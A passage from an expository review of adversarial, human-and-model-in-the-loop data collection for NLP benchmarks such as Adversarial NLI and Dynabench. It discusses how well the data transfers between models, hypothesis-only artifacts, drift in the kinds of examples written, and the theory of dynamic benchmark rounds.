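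Later results with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are more encouraging. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested 72 combinations of dataset, selection method and pair of models. The second model did better with data selected using the first than with random data in 40 combinations, worse in 17 and about the same in 15. When they left out results from before the first 500 labels, the counts were 56, 5 and 11. This may be partly because these three models resemble each other more than the ones Lowell and colleagues used.

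The selection method mattered more than the choice of models. Picking the examples a model was most uncertain about gave worse results than random data in 11 of 24 combinations, while a method that also spread its choices over different kinds of example gave worse results in only 2. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that selecting by uncertainty alone picks clusters of similar examples, and that models differ more on these clusters than on the task as a whole. If adversarial data works the same way, a dataset built on many tricks should transfer to other models better than one in which writers repeat a trick that works. The comparison is loose, though, because people who try to fool a model write new texts instead of picking existing ones.

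### Are the tests unfair to the attacked model?

Selection makes an adversarial test especially hard for the model that people attacked, as with RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI. Phang and colleagues measured how much this distorts comparisons between models, mostly using software-filtered tests. They used an adapted version of AFLite to remove examples that were easy for one model from ordinary test sets for four tasks. They did this with each of 18 models as the filter and ranked all 18 on every filtered test.

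Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest one. Almost every model also fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pre-trained network as the model, and none rose. The rest of the ranking was unstable too. One possible explanation is that all the models were close to guessing on the hardest tests, so a few answers could change their order. The filters also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed.

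Phang and colleagues could not reach a firm conclusion about tests that people write, because they had only Adversarial NLI and the questions from *Beat the AI* to study. BERT and RoBERTa, the only two of their 18 models that people had written tests against, were also weaker than the models that distorted the rankings most when used as filters. As in the filtering experiments, the tests were harder for all the models, and there were signs of an extra penalty for the attacked model.

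The scores in *Beat the AI* allow a rough estimate of that penalty. After training on all of SQuAD, RoBERTa beat BERT by about 4 F1 points on the BiDAF questions, which were aimed at neither model. Its lead grew to almost 8 points on the questions aimed at BERT, but it trailed by 2 on those aimed at RoBERTa. Being the target therefore seems to lower a model's F1 by about 4 to 6 points. (In another set of runs in the same paper, BERT scored 6 points lower on the questions aimed at it, which would make its penalty larger.) The estimate is rough because the three sets also differ in difficulty and content.

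A model can remain at a disadvantage on questions written to fool it even after training on such questions. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, BERT still beat RoBERTa on the questions aimed at RoBERTa, and RoBERTa beat BERT on those aimed at BERT. In Nie and colleagues' results, XLNet did worse than RoBERTa on MultiNLI and round 1, but better on rounds 2 and 3, which workers had written to fool RoBERTa. When adversarial tests are used to choose between two models, it therefore matters whether one of them, or a close relative, was the target.

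### Several models in the loop

A common suggestion is to put several models in the loop, so that the data depends less on any one of them. How much this helps depends on how the models differ. Bartolo and colleagues recommend it because of their results with retrained copies of a model. A group of copies trained with different random seeds would filter out some questions that exploit a single training run, but these are a minority of the questions by the paper's figures. Adversarial NLI used ensembles of this kind, and their members still shared most of their weaknesses.

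Collecting data against a combination of different networks should make it more useful for other models. Kiela and colleagues propose using many of the best current networks, each with several seeds, and the fourth round of natural language inference on Dynabench used two different networks for this reason. They did not report whether the resulting data transferred better to other models. None of these projects compared an ensemble with a single model while keeping the writers, texts and pay the same.

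The dataset also depends on which members a writer must fool. If each example is tested against a randomly chosen member of the group, as in Adversarial NLI, an example that would fool $m$ of the $k$ members succeeds with probability $m/k$. Weaknesses that many members share are therefore the most likely to enter the dataset, but some that are peculiar to a few members still get in. Requiring writers to fool every member would keep those out. It would also lower the success rate and raise the cost, and every member would score zero on the resulting test. Choosing randomly among different networks spreads the penalty for being a target across all of them, but a network outside the group still has an advantage over those inside it.

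Phang and colleagues expect that an ensemble would make filtered tests less unfair but would take much more computing. They don't expect it to stop the filter from favouring examples with disputed labels, which happened with every model they tried. An ensemble also can't include models that don't exist yet. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a varied ensemble is a reasonable stand-in for future models only if its members are already fairly good at the task. BiDAF is a partial counterexample, since questions aimed at it alone were useful for training two much better models.

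## Does writing against a model remove annotation artifacts, or replace them?

Nie and colleagues hoped their workers would break the patterns that give away the label in SNLI and MultiNLI. Those patterns no longer give away the label on the Adversarial NLI test sets, but weaker new ones replaced them. After training on Adversarial NLI, a model that sees only the hypothesis still labels 42% to 51% of the test examples correctly, when chance is 33%.

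### Two predictions

Writing against a model might remove artifacts because people can fool a model that relies on a cue by writing examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. Suppose a model has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction, and a passage mentions that a hall was empty when the guard arrived. A worker can write "Nobody was in the hall", which must be true given the passage, and the model will probably label it a contradiction. Adding this example to the training data makes "nobody" slightly less predictive of the label. Nie and colleagues expected this to continue "until the bias is mitigated".

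Removing an artifact by adding counterexamples could take a lot of them. If 900 of the 1,000 training hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, adding 100 counterexamples lowers the share only from 90% to 82%. Lowering it to a third, where the word no longer helps predict contradiction, would take 1,700. Adversarial NLI has only about 10,000 confirmed errors in its training set, spread over every trick the workers used, and developers usually mix them with 943,000 older examples.

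The same bonus may also replace old artifacts with new ones, because a worker who finds a trick that fools the model earns most by repeating it. If the trick goes with a particular label, it becomes a new artifact. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that annotators may concentrate on a few properties of the model, and that adversarial examples can give rare events too much weight. Projects on Dynabench and before it show signs of both removal and replacement. Dinan and colleagues' workers used far less profanity when they had a model to fool, but more sentences with "not", and the hate speech analysts reused whole templates.

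### What the hypothesis gives away

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone and compared it with models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where "all data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI (ANLI).

| Input and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
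| Hypothesis only, all data | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Both sentences, ANLI | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| Hypothesis only, ANLI | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |

The third row is the evidence for removal. Cues learned from SNLI and MultiNLI give 62% to 72% accuracy on those datasets' own test sets but don't help on ANLI's. This was partly bound to happen, because only examples that fooled the attacked models could enter ANLI's test sets. Those models had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, so a hypothesis with the same cues to the right label would rarely have fooled them.

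The last row is the evidence for replacement. A hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI beats chance by 8 to 18 points. Since the old cues fail on these tests, it must be using at least some different ones. Nie and colleagues call this slightly above chance and attribute it to how people phrase things, such as using more negation in contradictions. "Slightly" fits rounds 2 and 3 but not round 1. The same model gets 47% on SNLI and 52% on MultiNLI, so the workers also kept some of the old habits. Those habits are probably most common in the failed attempts, which make up most of the training set and never appear in the tests.

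One of the new cues may be numbers. Williams and colleagues had a linguist mark which kinds of reasoning decide the label of each example in the development sets. In round 1, numerical reasoning mattered in 41% of examples, but only 17% of those were neutral, where a third would be expected. A model that sees an age or a date in a hypothesis can therefore do better than chance by ruling out "neutral". (The linguist marked pairs of sentences, so this works only when the number is in the hypothesis.)

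Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, independently ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets. Their RoBERTa model beat the most common label by 38 points on SNLI, 24 on MultiNLI and 15 on ANLI. Adversarial collection therefore seems to have produced a dataset with weaker artifacts, though ANLI also has less training data from which to learn them. They found little improvement after ANLI's second round, with hypothesis-only scores of 51.0%, 48.1% and 48.1% on the three rounds. They conclude that attempts to remove bias have produced datasets with different kinds of bias, or harder datasets that still contain giveaways.

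### Is the full model just reading the hypothesis?

On rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, a model that reads both sentences barely beats one that reads only the hypothesis, scoring 48.9% against 46.3% on round 2 and 44.4% against 42.8% on round 3. Nie and colleagues concluded that the test examples were too hard for the best models of the time. They also considered whether the training data was bad, but rejected this because RoBERTa trained only on ANLI does well on MultiNLI.

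On round 3, the full model scored 49.8% and the hypothesis-only model 48.1%, but the similarity is largely a coincidence, because the full model gets many of its correct answers in a different way from the hypothesis-only model. Saxon and colleagues checked whether the two models get the same examples right, and found that both were right on only about 27% of examples (their published agreement rates imply 30%). If the two models' successes were independent, both would be right on 24%.

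Selection also brings the full model's score closer to the hypothesis-only model's. Workers tried to fool only models that read both sentences, so the full model starts well below chance on rounds 2 and 3, while a hypothesis-only model starts near chance.

Results from newer models support Nie and colleagues' explanation. The two best language models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 comparison averaged over 75% on ANLI without being trained on it for the test, so they had little opportunity to learn the habits of its writers unless they had seen the dataset earlier. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues looked for such contamination in six Llama and Mistral models and found almost no effect on scores. The sentence pairs must therefore contain enough information to work out most of the labels. The giveaways remain a problem for any model trained on ANLI, so scores from models without that training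 are easier to trust. This evidence is indirect, because a high score from a model given both sentences does not measure how much a newer model could learn from the hypothesis alone.

### Artifacts with a control group

Unlike ANLI, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* has a control group. Its workers wrote hypotheses about ten passages over 20 rounds, with no model (standard), a fixed model (static) or a retrained one (dynamic). The only two labels were entailment and everything else. The first and third rows below are the published artifact measures, in per cent, and the other two are the baselines for interpreting them.

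| | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Accuracy of always guessing the more common label | 58.5 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Entailment among hypotheses that share over 90% of their words with the passage | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |
| Entailment among all hypotheses | 41.5 | 43.7 | 45.4 |

Hypothesis-only accuracy is almost 6 points lower for dynamic data than for standard data, partly because the standard data has less balanced labels, which makes guessing easier. Hypothesis-only accuracy exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the more common label by 17 points in the standard data, 13 in the static data and 15 in the dynamic data. The reduction is small, and retraining the model between rounds did not add to it.

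The word-overlap cue shrank much more. In the standard data, a hypothesis made up of words from the passage is 13 points more likely than average to be entailed, compared with 2 points in the dynamic data. The argument for removal predicts this drop, because models are known to rely on word overlap and a writer can easily break the cue by rearranging the passage's words into something false.

The hypothesis-only figures may also partly reflect knowledge of the passages rather than writing habits. With about 700 hypotheses for each of the ten passages, a model can learn facts from the passages, such as the name of Michael Faraday's mother, and use those facts to judge new hypotheses without seeing the text. Adversarial workers may have lowered the score simply by writing about less obvious facts.

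### Did models stop using the old shortcuts?

Even if the new data has fewer artifacts, a model trained on both old and new data may keep its old shortcuts. Nie and colleagues tested this with the Hard part of SNLI, where hypothesis-only cues fail, and with stress tests that other researchers had built around particular weaknesses. The table gives RoBERTa's scores with and without ANLI in its training data. Where a stress test has two versions, the score is for the one based on MultiNLI's matched genres.

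| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Hard part | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Misleading negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Misleading word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |

For RoBERTa, ANLI was particularly useful for only two of the four stress tests in the table, numbers and antonyms, although Nie and colleagues write that it appears particularly useful for all four. Training on ANLI made the model much better at reasoning about numbers, which workers had often used to fool it, but hardly affected its weakness for negation and word overlap, two of the best-known shortcuts. This isn't surprising, because the training data contained so few confirmed errors and so many older examples.

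### Drift towards what fools the model

Writers who are paid to fool a model may also change the subject matter of a dataset. Nie and colleagues marked the types of inference in 500 development examples per round and found that numerical reasoning fell from 38% in round 1 to 32% in round 2. For round 3, their table gives 10%, but their text gives 17%. The table's three-round average of 27% fits the 10% figure.

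Williams and colleagues' linguist covered all 3,200 development examples, a job of several hundred hours. An example could have several types.

| Type of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical: quantities, dates, ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | about 40% |
| Basic: negation, synonyms, comparisons, cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | about 42% |
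| Reference: who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | about 33% |
| Tricky: wordplay, rearranged sentences, hints | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | about 26% |
| Reasoning: outside facts, plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | about 73% |

Williams and colleagues explain why the types should shift. If the round 1 model handles numbers badly, workers will write numerical examples to fool it. The next model learns from those examples and is fooled by numbers less often, so fewer numerical examples reach the later sets. The fall in numerical examples from 40.8% to 20.3% looks like a clear case of this.

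The last column suggests otherwise, because numerical reasoning stayed at about 40% on Wikipedia passages in every round. Williams and colleagues do not publish this column, but it can be calculated from their figures for each round and kind of text and the number of Wikipedia examples per round. The overall share fell because round 3 added other kinds of text, such as fiction, where only 3.5% of examples were numerical. Williams and colleagues warn that the kind of text probably has a large effect on their results.

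So workers kept using numbers even after tens of thousands of adversarial examples. The models had still learned something, since the average probability that RoBERTa gave to the correct label on the numerical examples from round 2 rose from 0.19 for the attacked model to 0.50 for its successor. The first figure was low because of how the examples were selected, though. Apparently numbers offer more than one trick, and workers who could no longer use one kind of sum found another.

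The increases in the other rows are less certain. The last column is based on only 200 examples, so each of its figures has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. A second linguist also marked 200 examples to check the categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the two linguists' agreement was 0.68 for numerical reasoning but only 0.16 for outside facts and plausibility.

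*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* gives better evidence of drift because it assigned writers to groups at random. The table counts the first words of questions in three sets of 1,130 questions each, for the group that attacked BERT.

| First word | Standard | Adversarial, random | Adversarial, fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
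| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers learned to ask for them less often, and when they did, the questions seldom fooled it. "When" questions fall by two thirds from the first column to the last. Questions about dates also fell in the group that attacked ELECTRA. The evidence for an increase in numerical reasoning is weaker. In samples of 100 questions, it appeared in 7 standard questions, 18 random adversarial ones and 11 that had fooled BERT, while the ELECTRA samples showed no increase. Some writers also tried to exploit the format. One asked for the number in the passage that was one digit less than the largest, although the instructions ruled out questions about the passage's structure.

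### The case against adversarial tests

The missing "when" questions illustrate Bowman and Dahl's objection that a test built from one model's failures leaves out what that model does well. A test made of BERT's failures contains few questions about dates, so a new model could lose the ability to find dates and still score nearly as well. Bowman and Dahl accept that adversarial methods can remove examples that are easy because of trivial artifacts, but argue that these methods tend to focus on a few kinds of failure instead of covering the task.

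They also point out that a developer could exploit such a test by training a new model on text that the attacked model never saw, so that the two make different mistakes. RoBERTa's low scores on the ANLI rounds written against it show that the distortion occurs.

One reply is that adversarial tests need not be used alone. Kiela and colleagues recommend conventional tests as well, which would show if a model had lost an easy skill. Bowman and Dahl similarly propose keeping a conventional benchmark for regular use and holding occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Because attackers in these competitions target each system directly, a system gains no advantage by differing from an earlier target.

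Another reply is that developers can add easy cases back to the training data or keep the attempts that failed to fool the model, as Nie and colleagues did. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* found slightly more variety in dynamic data than in standard data, contrary to the worry that adversarial data is less diverse.

Bowman and Dahl would rather fix ordinary data collection. They cite OCNLI, a Chinese dataset whose creators paid bonuses for avoiding overused words. But in Saxon and colleagues' tests, a hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 25 points on OCNLI, about as much as on MultiNLI and well above the 15 points on ANLI. The comparison is rough because the languages and networks differ. A likely reason the artifacts persist in OCNLI is that they lie in what people choose to say as well as in the words they use. A hypothesis-only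 model trained on MultiNLI's English sentences still scored 55% on human translations into 14 other languages.

Editing did better on this measure. In one dataset, workers changed existing SNLI sentences so that a different label became correct, and the hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by only 5 points. That dataset has just 8,300 training examples, which also limits what a model can learn from them. Still, the result suggests that asking people for near-copies with different labels, as Vidgen and colleagues did for half of their later hate speech entries, targets this kind of artifact more directly than asking them to fool a model.

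I think Bowman and Dahl are right about tests that target a single model, and that ANLI scores should be reported alongside scores on an ordinary test. Their argument is much weaker against adversarial training data that is mixed with other data.

### Habits of individual writers

Some artifacts are specific to individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. In all three, a few people had written most of the examples. Adding the writer's identity to BERT's input raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4% and on MultiNLI from 82.9% to 84.5%. BERT could also identify the most productive CommonsenseQA writers from their questions alone.

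They then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On MultiNLI, it fell by up to 5 points for some groups and rose for others.

Geva and colleagues tested whether BERT did worse on new writers' questions because those questions were harder. They moved 10% to 30% of a productive writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the questions were hard in themselves, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so BERT had done worse because it had not learned the writer's habits. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and has more writers. They recommend having different people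 write the training and test sets.

Nie and colleagues cite this work as their reason for reserving some workers for the ANLI test sets. RoBERTa fell further behind on those workers' examples as more of the data went into training:

| RoBERTa's training data | All test examples | Reserved workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER | 32.8 | 33.7 | +0.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 35.8 | 36.8 | +1.0 |
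| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| Plus all three rounds | 53.7 | 49.7 | −4.0 |

BERT shows the same pattern. The effect is modest, closer to the results for MultiNLI than to those for OpenBookQA.

However, the reserved workers attacked the same models as everyone else. If many people discover the same trick, it will appear in the reserved workers' examples too, and a model that has learned it will do well on both groups' examples. The check can therefore detect personal habits but not artifacts that come from the shared target. Detecting those would require test examples from people who had attacked a different model or no model.

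## What happens when the rounds continue?

Adversarial NLI stopped after three rounds and the English hate speech project after four, so neither shows what happens over many more rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* reports a 20-round experiment with a control group. On test examples that nobody had written to fool a model, ordinary writing was the best training data at first, but adversarial data overtook it and finished well ahead. A mathematical analysis from 2022 proves that progress can stall after three rounds. The two results are compatible, mainly because the theory describes a worst case and assumes that each round reveals far more than a real one does.

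### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Running the loop for years on a broad task would cost too much, so the researchers limited the task to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. The subjects include the childhood of the physicist Michael Faraday, early experiments on yellow fever, a battle and a badly made squirrel cage. With so few texts, a few hundred new examples can noticeably improve a model, and a round took about a day.

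Three separate groups of 104 to 121 Mechanical Turk workers took part, and each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 55 per paragraph. The static group wrote against a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. The dynamic group started with the same model, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything the group had written so far. Workers wrote ten hypotheses in a row about one paragraph, which gave them time to learn how the model behaved.

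At least three other people labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a hypothesis if all three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more people voted. This left between 6,911 and 7,684 of each group's 11,000 hypotheses.

For the main test, three of the researchers wrote 680 new examples about the same paragraphs, and five other specialists wrote 320. They had no model in the loop and aimed for varied, challenging examples. Fifteen workers then labelled each example, and the researchers dropped 21 on which fewer than ten workers chose the intended label. Five more workers per example provided the human score of 93.2%.

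### The lead changes hands

For the first four rounds, the standard data produced the most accurate model. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the dynamic model scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the standard model, whose accuracy must therefore have been about 79%. The static model scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

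Dynamic examples cost about twice as much as standard ones because people took longer to write and check them, so the budget for 20 dynamic rounds would pay for 40 standard rounds. Models trained on dynamic data would probably still have ended up better on an equal budget, since more standard data had stopped helping much, but they would have pulled ahead later. A project that can afford only a few rounds might do better with standard data.

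The rate at which workers fooled the dynamic model fell over the 20 rounds, probably because retraining made the model harder to fool, at least on these ten paragraphs. In most projects, such a fall could also mean that the attacks had become weaker. A general decline in skill or effort is unlikely here, because the static group attacked the original model at the same time and under the same rules, and its success rate stayed roughly constant.

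The advantage of dynamic data was smaller for ALBERT, a newer network which no worker had tried to fool. ALBERT scored 69.1% on the expert test before it saw any of the new data. Training raised this to 83.1% with the standard data, 84.6% with the static data and 85.8% with the dynamic data. Most of the improvement came from having any examples about these paragraphs. Writing against a fixed model added 1.5 points, and retraining that model added another 1.2. The combined 2.7 points is about half of RoBERTa's advantage. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that a current language model would gain as much as RoBERTa did.

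The researchers stopped after round 20 because accuracy on their validation data had begun to level off. By then the model had trained on about 700 examples for each paragraph and still scored 9 points below humans.

### Why would ordinary data win early?

The researchers suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, while a large one eventually covers more of the task. To support this, they compared equal numbers of examples from each group:

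| | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

The evidence that dynamic examples are more complex is stronger than the evidence that they are more varied. Syntactic complexity rose over the rounds only in the dynamic group, as we would expect if workers had to write harder sentences to fool a better model. The dynamic data has 8% more distinct words and 10% more distinct word pairs than the same number of standard examples, but its examples are also 20% longer, which could explain both differences. The similarity measure, which compares whole examples, shows slightly more variety in the dynamic data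 than in the standard data. But it shows slightly less in the static data, even though the static data trained better models than the standard data did.

Later theory may explain the crossover. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of model, that when selecting from a dataset it is best to keep the hard examples if data is plentiful and the easy ones if data is scarce. The same rule would favour ordinary data in early rounds and adversarial data later. The link is only a guess, partly because "hard" may mean something different in the theory. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), for instance, hard examples are those close to the boundary between two labels, but a worker can also fool a model with an example far from that boundary if the model has learned something wrong.

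### What ten paragraphs can show

The test examples are about the same ten paragraphs as the training data, so they measure how well a model handles new statements about texts it was trained on. Facts learned in training can help, as they can on the hypothesis-only test. For example, one test hypothesis says that Faraday's wife was named Margaret Hastwell, which was his mother's name.

All three models could have memorized facts, so memorization by itself doesn't explain why the dynamic model did best. But the dynamic data may have covered more facts, including less obvious ones. For example, in round 20, a worker fooled the model by writing that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which follows from the statement that his father was one of ten children. Covering a paragraph this thoroughly helps on a test about that paragraph but may not help on tests about anything else.

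The researchers tested the models on other texts using MultiNLI and HANS, a test designed to detect models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. The dynamic data gave no advantage on either test, as all three final models did about as well as the original one. The HANS result is a little surprising, because word overlap was a weaker clue to the label in the dynamic data than in the standard data. Perhaps 7,000 examples are too few to change how a model behaves when it has already trained on more than 900,000.

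The researchers argue that collecting dynamic data on many more texts could make models robust in general. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it. A direct test would collect data on some paragraphs and then measure accuracy on others.

The result weakens the conclusion of *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* that adversarial data mostly helps on adversarial tests, because the experts were not trying to fool a model. But they were trying to write challenging examples, which may resemble adversarial data more than ordinary sentences do. Each collection method also ran only once, with different workers, so differences between the workers may explain some of the result.

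### The loop as mathematics

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed an idealized version of the loop. In their main model, labels are always correct, data is unlimited and annotators find every mistake a classifier makes. These assumptions favour the method, so any limits that remain are more worrying.

Let $D$ be the distribution of all the inputs that matter, and let $f$ be a classifier that labels them all correctly. The process starts from ordinary data, $D_0$, which for simplicity we can take to be the same as $D$. Each round, numbered from $t = 0$, has three steps:

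1. Developers train a classifier $h_t$ on the current data, $D_t$.
2. Annotators return $\bar{D}_t$, which contains every input that $h_t$ gets wrong, in the proportions in which these inputs occur in $D$.
3. Developers mix the original data with all the mistakes found so far, giving each part equal weight:

$$D_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+2}\left(D_0 + \bar{D}_0 + \bar{D}_1 + \dots + \bar{D}_t\right)$$

Training is imperfect, so each classifier can have an error of up to $\epsilon$ on its own training data:

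$$P_{x \sim D_t}\big(h_t(x) \neq f(x)\big) \leq \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, a classifier can get a tenth of its training data wrong. The final answer to each input is the majority vote of all the classifiers.

A perfect learner ($\epsilon = 0$) never repeats a mistake, because every earlier mistake is in its training data and it gets all its training data right. So at most one classifier in the whole sequence is wrong on any given input. Three classifiers are enough for a perfect vote, because two correct ones always outvote a wrong one. A single classifier may still be poor, but there can't be many poor ones. Since their mistakes don't overlap, at most ten can be wrong on at least 10% of inputs.

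An imperfect learner can repeat earlier classifiers' mistakes. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the average error over the $t+1$ parts of the training data, so the error on any one part can be as high as $(t+1)\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the second classifier can repeat up to 20% of the first one's mistakes, and the third can repeat up to 30%. For the tenth classifier, each part is a tenth of the data, so it can repeat all of an earlier classifier's mistakes and stay within the limit. Shirali and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

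Even so, the first three rounds help. A vote among $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ fails only where at least two of them are wrong. Since $h_0$ is wrong on at most $\epsilon$ of all inputs and $h_1$ repeats at most $2\epsilon$ of those mistakes, both are wrong on at most $2\epsilon^2$ of inputs. The same reasoning gives $3\epsilon^2$ for $h_0$ and $h_2$, and $6\epsilon^2$ for $h_1$ and $h_2$. Adding these up gives

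$$\text{error of the vote} \leq 2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2$$

This is an $O(\epsilon^2)$ bound, meaning the error is at most a constant times $\epsilon^2$. For an accurate learner, the improvement is large. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the guaranteed error falls from 1% to 0.11%. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 11%, slightly worse than the 10% that a single classifier already guarantees.

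### A mistake that survives every round

Shirali and colleagues also prove, by constructing a case where it happens, that further rounds may never bring the error below $\epsilon^2/8$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that limit is 0.00125, or one input in 800.

Suppose there are 800 equally common inputs, and each of the first 20 classifiers gets 20 of them wrong. One of these mistakes is the same every time, and the other 19 are new. The annotators report the repeated mistake in every round, but along with 19 others, so it never makes up more than 5% of the training data. A learner that is allowed to get 10% of its training data wrong can therefore keep making that mistake. The 19 new mistakes also fit within the 10% limit, because they are rare in the ordinary data and none of the earlier reports include them.

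After 20 classifiers, the process can start repeating. Each set of old mistakes is now such a small part of the training data that a new classifier can be an exact copy of an earlier one. All the classifiers get the same input wrong, so every possible vote among them gets it wrong too.

This floor holds for some distribution and some sequence of classifiers, but not for all. With the same $\epsilon$, a different sequence could reach zero error. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

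Three rounds guarantee an error of at most $11\epsilon^2$, which is 88 times the lower bound of $\epsilon^2/8$, so extra rounds could still reduce the error many times over. Shirali and colleagues call three rounds optimal in the sense that no number of extra rounds can guarantee a higher power of $\epsilon$, such as $\epsilon^3$.

### Does the worst case happen in practice?

Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop without human annotators, using CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour images in ten classes) and a sample of 50,000 SNLI examples. For each dataset, they trained a small network and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so they knew that a network of that kind could classify all the remaining examples correctly. They then trained a series of new networks, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones had got wrong.

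In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the majority vote stopped falling before it reached zero. Runs that more closely resembled the construction in the proof tended to end with higher error. The researchers measured this resemblance by how often the vote repeated a mistake that two classifiers shared. On CIFAR-10, this score after four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the error after 25 rounds, compared with 0.18 for the error after four rounds. On SNLI, the score after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error.

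So the kind of repeated mistake in the proof also occurs when nobody constructs it deliberately. But the networks were tiny even for 2022, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, while RoBERTa has hundreds of millions. Large networks can fit their training data much more closely, which makes $\epsilon$ smaller and lowers the floor. The simulations also only reweighted a fixed set of examples, whereas people can write new ones.

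### Attacking the vote instead of the newest model

In the 800-input example, the repeated mistake remains because annotators always attack the newest classifier. If they attacked the majority vote instead, that one input would be the only mistake left to report. Shirali and colleagues use this idea in a hierarchical design. After three ordinary rounds, annotators look for mistakes made by the majority vote of the three classifiers. Those mistakes go into the starting data for another three rounds, and the process repeats once more. The final answer is a majority vote among the three votes.

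This takes nine rounds of model building and reduces the error to $O(\epsilon^3)$, with a worst-case floor of $\epsilon^3/2$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the floor is 0.0005, less than half the earlier floor. But the constant in the proof is large (543), so the guarantee improves on the three-round guarantee only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.02. The three blocks also have to run one after another, since teams working separately might find the same weaknesses.

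A related technique, boosting, can avoid the floor altogether. It trains each new classifier mainly on inputs that the current group gets wrong or only narrowly right, so a mistake that every classifier shares keeps gaining weight until one of them learns it. In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues show that the error after $t$ rounds of boosting is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-2\epsilon)^2\, t}{2}\right)$$

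With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this drops below 0.00125 after 21 rounds and keeps falling towards zero. They consider it impractical for this purpose because each round's data has to match exact weights that depend on every possible input.

That obstacle is smaller when a computer can check the answers. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of boosting for language models that reason step by step. A program checks the models' final answers to a large supply of prompts, and a teacher writes worked solutions only for those that the group of models gets wrong. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors. Halving the target error hardly changes the number of worked solutions needed, whereas it would roughly double that number without this selection.

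Repeated rounds of training on failures can therefore keep helping, in principle. But the proof relies on conditions that projects like Adversarial NLI don't meet. In the proof, the prompts come from the distribution the developer cares about, instead of from people looking for weaknesses. Checking an answer takes almost no effort, and the whole group of models contributes to the final answer. The proof also assumes that some model of the chosen type could get every answer right.

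### Can both results be right?

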